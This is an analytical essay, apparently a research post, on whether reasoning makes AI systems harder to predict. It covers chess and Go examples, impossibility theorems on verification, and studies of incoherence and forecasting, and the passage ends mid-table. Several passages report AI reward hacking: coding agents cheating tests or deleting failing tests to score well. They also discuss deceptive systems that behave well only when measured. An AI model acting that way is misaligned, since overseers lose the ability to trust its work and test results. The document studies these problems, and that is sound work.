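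Developers could also have trained for that class of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it has not explained the jump in the model's score. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. We would expect this pattern from Sutskever's first student, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on similar games. There seems to be no comparable result for Astra.

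Outside games the evidence is mixed. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's claim is accurate, this is impressive generalisation, but Anthropic sells the model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A model can fall short at a job for many reasons besides poor generalisation, such as missing context, but Sutskever's puzzle about high test scores and disappointing work remains.

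ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because ARC Prize's games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Sutskever's teenager learns to drive among other drivers, who are less predictable, and gets no score after each attempt. A fair test of Sutskever's claim would start a model and a person on the same unfamiliar job and count the mistakes each made before becoming reliable. For now, "dramatically worse" seems too strong for short, self-contained problems, but it is probably still right about how much data it takes to produce a capable model.

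## Why reasoning can make a system harder to predict

Sutskever supported his claim about reasoning with only a few sentences. In *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he says that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes", and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deep learning has so far mostly reproduced quick human intuition.
2. People can predict a system that does this, because they have the same intuitions.
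3. Reasoning goes beyond intuition.
4. The best chess programs reason, and even the best human players find them unpredictable.
5. So AI systems will become less predictable as they reason more.

The second premise is partly a reconstruction. Sutskever said that deep learning is very predictable because it replicates intuition, but he didn't explain the connection. The obvious explanation is that people share the intuitions being replicated. The premise fits poorly with his remark moments earlier that language models are strangely unreliable and get confused. Perhaps he meant that people can predict what sort of thing a model will get right, and that its mistakes are a separate problem.

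The chess example also supports only the weaker conclusion that a very strong reasoner can be hard to predict. It doesn't show that more reasoning always makes a system harder to predict. A model that guesses the product of 17 and 24 might write any of several numbers, but one that works it out will write 408. Anyone who can do the multiplication will find the second model easier to predict.

Sutskever's only example in the transcript is chess. Reuters added the 37th move of a 2016 game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, and suggested that reasoning through millions of options could make any outcome non-obvious. AlphaGo's move surprised experts, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. The program combined neural networks that evaluated positions with a search that looked ahead. One network had been trained on human games to predict strong players' moves,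 and DeepMind reported that the program estimated the chance of a human playing this move at about 1 in 10,000. The search favoured the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game. This is arguably a better example than chess, because the network that imitated human intuition would hardly ever have chosen the move that the search led AlphaGo to play.

### Three kinds of predictability

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program. Action-level predictability is how well an observer can predict the agent's steps, such as which file it will open first. Outcome-level predictability is how well the observer can predict the result, such as whether the program will work afterwards. Run-to-run variance is how much the agent's actions or answers differ when the company gives it the same task again.

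Sutskever's argument is about predicting a system's individual actions. When grandmasters call a chess program unpredictable, they mean that they can't guess its next move, though they are usually sure who will win.

The argument also doesn't depend on run-to-run variance. A chess program can be set up to always play the same move in the same position, and a grandmaster who has never seen the position still won't know which move that is. Random token sampling would make a language model's output vary between runs even if the model never reasoned. High variance limits how well anyone can predict a system's actions, but those actions can still be hard to predict when variance is low. An observer who has seen the same run before can expect it again, but this doesn't help with a new task.

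### Predicting a better player

The oldest argument that reasoning can make a system harder to predict comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI safety, Vinge concluded that all writers face this problem when they imagine minds greater than their own.

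The same argument applies to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than it was, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people making predictions without a machine's help.

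In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy generalised the argument to superintelligence with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

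The proof is consistent with a weaker player being quite good at predicting a stronger one. Someone could predict nine moves out of ten and still lose every game because of the tenth. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He also suggests, as a simple heuristic, that the amount of surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the system and the observer. But a weaker player can also surprise a stronger one, so that difference can't be the only factor. AlphaGo was the stronger player in the 2016 match and took it by four games to one. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned about the same low probability as its own move 37, and he won.

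Vinge's argument depends on how skilled a system is, whether or not it reasons. A network that played superhuman chess in a single pass, without looking ahead, would be just as hard to predict as an equally strong one that did look ahead. Reasoning matters only because it is one way for a system to become better than the people watching it. When people already know the best action, such as answering 408 to 17 times 24, more skill makes a system more predictable.

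### Options that nobody considered

A person choosing a chess move seriously considers only a few of the 30 or so that the rules usually allow. A program can examine far more, including moves that look absurd until one sees what follows ten moves later. People can predict only the options that occur to them, so a system that searches more options will sometimes choose one they hadn't considered.

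A system can be hard to predict even if it is not very capable. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a program may be less competent than people overall and still search a part of the search space that people find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. It would explain why a mediocre coding agent can sometimes pass a test with a trick its developers never imagined, as in the cheating runs that complicated METR's time horizon estimates.

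In the harder case, people would not recognise the option as a good one even if they saw it. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person would see why running cool river water over the surfaces might work, but would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner, because it depends on facts that nobody knew at the time. In this case, an observer who failed to think of the option could not solve the problem by asking the system to list its options.

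The range of available actions therefore matters as much as the quality of the search. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player can't do better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. A novice can't foresee everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows without understanding its search that it can only make legal moves. A coding agent with a command line and an internet connection has no such limits, or at least none that anyone has written down.

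### How choices multiply

A long task is hard to predict even if each step is fairly ordinary. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and has three plausible options at each. The number of possible paths is

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

or about 3.5 billion. If all the options are equally likely, an observer who guesses one complete path has a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of being right. An observer who knows the agent well does better but still suffers from the multiplication. Someone who predicts each step with 90% accuracy will foresee all 20 steps about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. At 99% per step the figure is 82%.

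This mechanism best fits Sutskever's phrase "the more it reasons", because it depends on the number of steps rather than on how clever they are. It would apply just as well to an agent that chose its steps at random.

How much this matters depends on whether different paths lead to different results. Many of the 3.5 billion paths may be the same for practical purposes. For example, it makes no important difference whether an agent reads the error message before or after it opens the file. Later steps may also correct earlier ones. An agent that edits the wrong line and sees the tests fail can go back and finish with the same repaired program as an agent that edited the right line first. In other tasks, an early choice rules out the alternatives. An agent that decides in its second step to rewrite a program in another language will, by its twentieth step, be doing entirely different work from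 one that keeps the original language. Reasoning increases the number of paths in both kinds of task, but it makes the result harder to predict only in the second kind.

### Computations without a shortcut

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. In 1950 Alan Turing considered a version of this claim, that a machine can never really surprise us. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes part of his reply: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." Turing explained that this was largely because he didn't calculate enough to work out what to expect from them. A programmer may therefore know every rule a machine follows without knowing what the machine will do.

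Delacroix (2021) notes that Turing gave a different answer near the end of the same paper, when he suggested that machines could learn. Modern AI makes that answer more important. The developers of a language model write the training procedure, but nobody writes its billions of weights, so nobody starts out knowing the rules, as Lovelace assumed someone would.

Sometimes an observer can predict a result without doing most of the calculation. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over once a minute, it will be heads up after 100 minutes, because 100 is even. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many programs allow no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. In one of his examples, a fixed rule turns a row of black and white cells into the next row. Each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on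 one line, but nobody has found a formula that directly gives the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row.

Reasoning can add steps that have no shortcut, and an observer must then do a comparable amount of work to learn where the chain of thought leads. A reader commenting on Arbital's page asked whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of search at that speed.

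Another computer could do it much faster. Anyone with a copy of a chess program can run it with the same settings from the same position and find out the next move before the original plays it. This takes no chess skill, so it is an exception to Vinge's argument, but it is less useful for predicting an agent that works in the world. The copy would have to receive the same web pages and replies from people, and some of these do not exist until the original has acted.

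A system with no shortcut for predicting every detail may still have one for predicting its overall pattern. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who described systems like Wolfram's rows of cells without the small-scale detail. They found that even some irreducible systems were predictable at this level. Similarly, people can predict the temperature of a gas without following its molecules.

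### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Some researchers have tried to turn these difficulties into theorems about AI. Most of these theorems derive from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If a checker that could do this existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

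Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm. They imagine a program that first runs a harmless program T and then injures people, so it causes harm if and only if T stops. A checker that could tell whether any given program is harmful could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

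These proofs are sound, but they are about a checker that must be right for every possible program. They don't prevent us from knowing that a particular program is harmless, such as one that prints one word and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that run for as long as possible before stopping. The record holder with five working states has only ten rules but takes 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 other programs of this size would ever stop. Although the general problem is undecidable, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases in 2024, with a proof that a computer could check, and confirmed the existing record.

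Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what it should, works for restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling, and that people run billions of programs without such proof and are rightly confident in them. They doubt that either point applies to superintelligence, which they assume could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and would have at least one harmful action available. The halting problem applies in full to even one such machine, because its input could describe any program.

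That assumption matters a great deal, because a system may be able to simulate any program without being built to act on the program's output. Real systems also have limited memory and time. A language model that can write at most 64,000 tokens will always stop. If it always picks its most probable token, one could in principle find out whether it ever writes a certain sentence by trying every input. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could finish. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which theorems about undecidability don't describe. A better method might reduce it for a particular system.

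The newest of these papers, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), similarly concedes that one fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment, though the work may be impractically large. Its main claim is that when a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can always tell, from a proof that the system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. This is a good reason not to treat a safety proof as permanent. It doesn't rule out checking a particular change before allowing it, and a developer could design the system to make only changes that someone can check. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a system has given up some of its generality. That may be so, but the theorem doesn't show how much it would lose in practice.

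Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from Rice's theorem. They agree that nobody can check an arbitrary AI model, and conclude that developers should build models from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that the model always stops. For example, nobody can predict which move a strong chess program will play, but its programmers can ensure that the move is legal by having it choose from a list of legal moves. Developers can thus rule out an action without predicting which of the others a system will take, which suggests that Yampolskiy is too quick to conclude that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. Writing a list of safe actions is much harder for a system that can run commands on a computer, because the same command may be harmless on one machine and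 disastrous on another.

### Why the result of a chess game is predictable

Chess federations rate players by the Elo system, which converts the difference D between two ratings into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player can be nearly certain of losing to a much stronger program without being able to predict its full sequence of moves. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a program rated 800 points above its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so it should take about 99 points from 100 games. Even if the opponent had a 50% chance of guessing each of the program's moves, which is generous for a weaker player, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

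An observer can predict the winner without predicting the moves only when the gap in strength is large. According to *Chess and Informatics*, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. That is 58% of the points, which corresponds to a difference of only about 58 rating points under the Elo formula. A spectator could not have predicted either the moves or the winner with much confidence.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He doesn't know which way his friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if they had started elsewhere in the city and taken completely different roads. He can predict their arrival because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

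Readers of the essay objected that a system can take an unpredictable path to a predictable end without being intelligent. A ball in a pinball machine does this, and so does a thermostat, which will keep a room at 20 degrees although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many guests will turn up. The thermostat is a fair example, but it supports the essay's point, since people choose the setting and the device adjusts its actions to reach it. The pinball is different because, as another reader replied, one can work out where the ball will end up from the chances of each bounce. Knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict how the game will end, because one also has to know that he is trying to win.

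Arbital explains why with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each of RandomBlue's turns, an observer estimates how likely the chess program Deep Blue would be to play each legal move in that position, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about the next move for both programs. But the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because RandomBlue will sooner or later play a bad move to which the observer gave a small probability.

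Surprising moves from the two programs also have different implications. If Deep Blue plays a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found something good that the observer missed, and the observer should expect to lose by more. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A measure of how surprising a system's actions are therefore cannot by itself distinguish unpredictability that comes from reasoning from noise.

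### When nobody knows the goal

Chess is a reassuring comparison because everybody knows the program's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote down what counts as a win, and the rules of chess don't change between games. Developers of a language model can score its behaviour in training, but they can't be sure which goal, if any, the finished model pursues. Similarly, if Yudkowsky had got into the car without knowing where his friend was going, he could have inferred from his friend's driving skill only that they would probably arrive somewhere his friend wanted to be.

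Nick Bostrom, in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy reproduces, suggested that people could predict much about a world run by superintelligences, because it would end up containing as much as possible of whatever they valued. He thought there might be fairly few plausible values to consider, since humans would be able to influence them. This may be right, but the difficulty is then finding out what the values are. Greater capability makes the prediction more reliable if people have identified the system's goal correctly, but otherwise it makes the result worse.

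An observer could try to infer a system's goal from its past behaviour, but several goals may fit the same behaviour, as with the measures of goal-directedness. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that past behaviour may not be enough to predict what a system will do even if the observer knows its goal. The result assumes that the agent makes the best choice according to its own world model, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where people have observed it.

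Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible do well. Among patients whose blood pressure is naturally good, half of those on A do well and all of those on B do. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. B may not be the better choice for them, because people with naturally good blood pressure may differ in other ways from people who have it because of a drug, and the data don't show how people taking the drug will respond.

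Bellot and colleagues write out two world models that both fit all the data. In the first model, B works for 80% of the patients on the second drug and A for 20%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer can watch the AI treat any number of the original patients without learning which model it has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose for those on the second drug. The observer can't predict how well the treatment will work either. If the first model is true and the AI has learned the other, it will choose A and help only 20% of these patients, even though the observer was right about its goal.

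An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Which of these holds, if either, depends partly on how common the new condition was in the old data. If nearly everyone already had good blood pressure, the two models could not disagree much. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

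An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can still predict something about its methods. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for, because power is useful for many purposes. Similarly, someone who doesn't know what a coding agent is working on might expect it to seek access to the files and enough time to finish. But these predictions are only about intermediate steps, which could lead to very good or very bad results.

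Another difference from chess is that how a system achieves its goal can matter, even when the goal is known. A chess win counts the same however the program gets it. An agent that a company asks to make all the tests pass can do so by repairing the program or by deleting the tests that fail. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. Even if the company is confident that the tests will pass, it can't infer from that which path the agent will take.

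## What experiments show about reasoning and predictability

If Sutskever is right, a model should be harder to predict when it reasons more. Researchers can test this because they can measure, and often change, how much a model reasons. Experiments so far have mostly examined results rather than individual actions, and the findings are mixed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) is the most detailed study, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They found that when models reason for longer, their mistakes vary more from one attempt to the next. But some ways of adding reasoning make a model's answers more consistent, and other researchers can now forecast fairly well which questions a model will get right.

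### The same mistake or a different one

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One system always says 2. Another says 2 or −2 at random. Both are wrong by 2 every time, so both have a squared error of 4. Hägele and colleagues split the error over many attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the system's average answer to the right one. Variance is the average squared distance from each answer to the system's own average. Incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

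| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 three times in four, otherwise −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

Hägele and colleagues chose this measure to distinguish two kinds of failure that matter for safety. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, which would appear as bias, while a "hot mess" system goes wrong differently each time. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

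Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system's answers become more consistent. If training cuts bias² from 3 to 0.1 and variance from 1 to 0.3, incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. They used multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software problems for an agent to fix (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the sample questions at the start of the prompt, so some of the variance there comes from the input rather than random token choices.

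The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated the incoherence of each group. Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning for all the leading models. On the software problems, they counted actions instead of measuring reasoning length, and incoherence rose with the number of actions too. It rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started from the lowest level. On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster.

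In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues also let the models answer such questions in their own words and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These answers also generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer.

What incoherence means for the software problems is easier to see with some algebra. A test of the repaired program either passes or fails. If it passes in a share p of the attempts, its average squared error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). So its incoherence is

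p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

which is just the pass rate. A test that fails every time counts as pure bias, even if the agent wrote different faulty code on each attempt. A test with an incoherence of 0.9 is one that the agent nearly always passes. For a whole set of tests, incoherence is the average pass rate, with more weight on the tests that fail more often.

Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty probably explains part of the result, though not in an obvious way. If a single test gets harder, its pass rate and its incoherence both fall. On software problems, failures in long tasks were more often ones that the agent could have avoided on another attempt, so trying again is more likely to help.

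### Reasoning that the model lengthens and reasoning that the user requests

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. The same was true of attempts that took more actions than the median on the software problems.

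The extra reasoning may not have caused the inconsistency, since a model might write more on a particular attempt because it has already become confused. An observer could still use length as a warning of inconsistency. If an unusually long attempt gives a wrong answer, another long attempt is less likely to repeat the mistake.

Users can also ask for more reasoning. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings, and for Sonnet 4 the researchers set limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Raising the setting or limit improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

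So a model can become more consistent when a user gives it a larger budget, even though it is least consistent on the attempts where it happens to reason longest. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget probably helps a model find its mistakes and backtrack. They could not check this in the commercial models, because the companies don't publish how their settings work. They counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait", which often marks a point where a model is revising its reasoning. On GPQA, the frequency of "Wait" had no clear relation to incoherence, and on MMLU, models that wrote it more often on a group of questions were more incoherent on that group. These results give their explanation little support.

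Hägele and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, who inserted "Wait" into a model's reasoning to make it continue and found that its answers varied more. Hägele and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues, who found that removing failed lines of reasoning made models more accurate, apparently because a failed attempt misleads the steps after it. If so, some long reasoning does cause mistakes, and the effect of extra length depends on whether the model uses it to correct itself or to build on an error.

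The budget comparison is better evidence about Sutskever's claim than the comparison of naturally long and short attempts, because the researchers changed the amount of reasoning and kept the model and questions the same. It is weak evidence against a general rule that more reasoning makes results less predictable, since it covers only one set of science questions and three commercial models, all now more than a year old.

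### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues found no simple relation between a model's size and its incoherence. They divided the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. They were also less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their incoherence stayed level or rose noisily. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern. Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did.

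Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The variance in this experiment came from using 4,096 different starting points. The transformers always chose their most probable token, so each would repeat the same path from the same starting point. The experiment therefore isn't about run-to-run variance in the usual sense.

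The third piece of evidence about intelligence and coherence is a 2023 survey of 15 people. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, others ranked the list by intelligence, and a separate group ranked it by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The result shows how people think about intelligence, but it is poor evidence about how AI systems will behave.

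### Averages, votes and smooth gains

Combining several attempts reliably makes results more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as expected mathematically. In the last row of the table above, bias² is 1 and variance is 3. Averaging three such answers reduces the variance to 1 and the incoherence to 0.5. Averaging 30 reduces the variance to 0.1 and the incoherence to about 0.09.

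When answers can't be averaged, software can choose the most common one, as DeepSeek did on competition problems. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it right 70% of the time. The majority of 15 independent attempts will be right about 95% of the time. But if the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 5% of the time. The majority answer is easier to predict than a single attempt in both cases, but in the second it is usually wrong. Close agreement between sampled answers is therefore good evidence that the next sample will agree with them, and weaker evidence that they are correct.

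Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect. Yue and colleagues found that models lost rare successes after this training, which suggests that their attempts had become more alike.

An agent can use these methods while planning, for example by writing 15 plans and choosing the most common one, but not after it has acted, such as by emailing a customer. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the world are often irreversible, so early errors may accumulate uncorrected.

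Average scores also tend to rise fairly smoothly as models get more computation for reasoning. Developers can therefore estimate a model's overall test score with more computation, but not which questions it will get right. According to the literature review by Hägele and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found that models that differ only in their random seed can have identical accuracy but disagree on 70% of individual predictions. However, several teams, including one led by Gema, have found tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate.

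### The dispute over what incoherence shows

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a known right answer, so their method is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. They also acknowledge that they didn't investigate why incoherence rises with length.

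Hägele and colleagues add an exception for badly chosen rewards. Bias can arise because a model fails to do what its training rewarded, or because the training rewarded something other than what people wanted. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias should shrink, but better models won't correct a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues think the reward in their tasks was close to what people wanted. Where the reward differs from what people want, they expect the resulting bias to dominate. For example, a coding agent that learned to delete failing tests because this earned a high score might do so consistently.

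*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the study draws conclusions about safety that its results can't support. The post accepts that incoherence rises with task length. But it objects that the study's measure counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same wrong answer, whereas in ordinary English an incoherent agent is one that is confused or ineffective. The post also says that incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the experiments on model size, and that the abstract emphasised the exceptions.

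One of the study's authors partly agreed and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes its relation to model size as inconsistent. These changes are a reasonable answer to the complaint about the word, but the paper's abstract still predicts that advanced AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

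The post also gives the example of a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the post questions whether that should reassure anyone. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that this would be a much better position. He argued that if such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would be less likely to stay the same between copies of the model or over time.

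He has a point about copies, since many copies with different goals would find it harder to work together against people. His argument about time is weaker, because the measure compares the results of separate attempts, not the steps within one. An agent that picked a different wrong goal on each run and pursued it competently to the end would have high incoherence, but a single run might still do a great deal of damage. The author who suggested the new name acknowledged that consistency within a single attempt is a separate property, which they hadn't studied.

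The post also objects that the study assumes AI systems won't deceive people about their goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. That is true only if it does so while researchers are measuring it, since a system that behaved well in every test would leave no errors to analyse.

### Forecasting success on individual questions

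Another way to study predictability is to forecast whether a model will succeed on a question before it tries. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. It introduces 18 scales that describe what a question requires, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or keeping track of what other people believe. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, mostly from 0 to 5. A nineteenth rating recorded how hard the answer was to guess.

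A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2, while the question's demand is 4. For their actual forecasts, they trained a program on the ratings of past questions and on whether each of 15 models had answered them correctly.

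They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They tested the program on new questions from familiar tasks, on unseen tasks, and on entire unseen benchmarks.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Questions right | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
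|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The program forecast the reasoning models almost as well as the others on familiar tasks, but clearly worse on new benchmarks. On those benchmarks, its forecasts scored between 0.68 and 0.73 for all six reasoning models, and between 0.78 and 0.83 for six of the seven other models trained to follow instructions. The exception was a very small Llama model.

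Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the test data. Their benchmarks contained few questions hard enough for the best models to fail reliably, so the program had few of their failures to learn from. They expect a wider range of questions to close much of the gap, which is plausible, but they haven't shown it. The gap is large enough to take seriously as possible support for Sutskever, though the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in other ways.

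AUROC also doesn't measure how often a model succeeds. Always predicting success would have been right 84% of the time for o1 and 71% of the time for GPT-4o. The program's probabilities on new benchmarks were also more accurate for o1, off by 1.5 percentage points on average compared with 5.8 for GPT-4o. So people could have been more confident that o1 would answer a question correctly, but they would have had more trouble picking out the questions it would get wrong.

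The method does better than the obvious alternatives. A forecast based only on a model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5, because it can't distinguish one question from another. On new benchmarks, a language model fine-tuned to make the forecasts averaged 0.69, compared with 0.75 for the ratings, with more weight given to the more accurate models. But all of these methods predict only success or failure on questions with known answers. They don't predict what a wrong answer will be, or what an agent will do on its way to a right one.

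### Reliability since 2024

Hernández-Orallo, Zhou and others were more pessimistic in a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They found that newer models got more questions right overall but still failed on some that people find easy. The newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older models would have avoided the question. As a result, users couldn't identify a range of easy questions on which they could fully trust a model.

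The paper is now mainly of historical interest for this question, because the models it tested came before o1 and had no reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. The forecasting method is partly a response to the problem the paper described. If users can't rely on their own sense of how difficult a task is, a program might judge the difficulty for them. Nature published a version of the forecasting work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

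More recent evidence suggests that reliability is improving, but slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. They used twelve metrics to measure whether an agent behaves consistently across runs, copes with small changes to a task, fails in predictable ways and avoids very serious errors. Recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a company that saw an agent's average score rise sharply could easily overestimate how much more reliable it had become. The study doesn't show what reasoning contributed, since capability can improve for many reasons.

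### Which kind of predictability the studies measured

| Evidence | Kind of predictability | Result |
|---|---|---|
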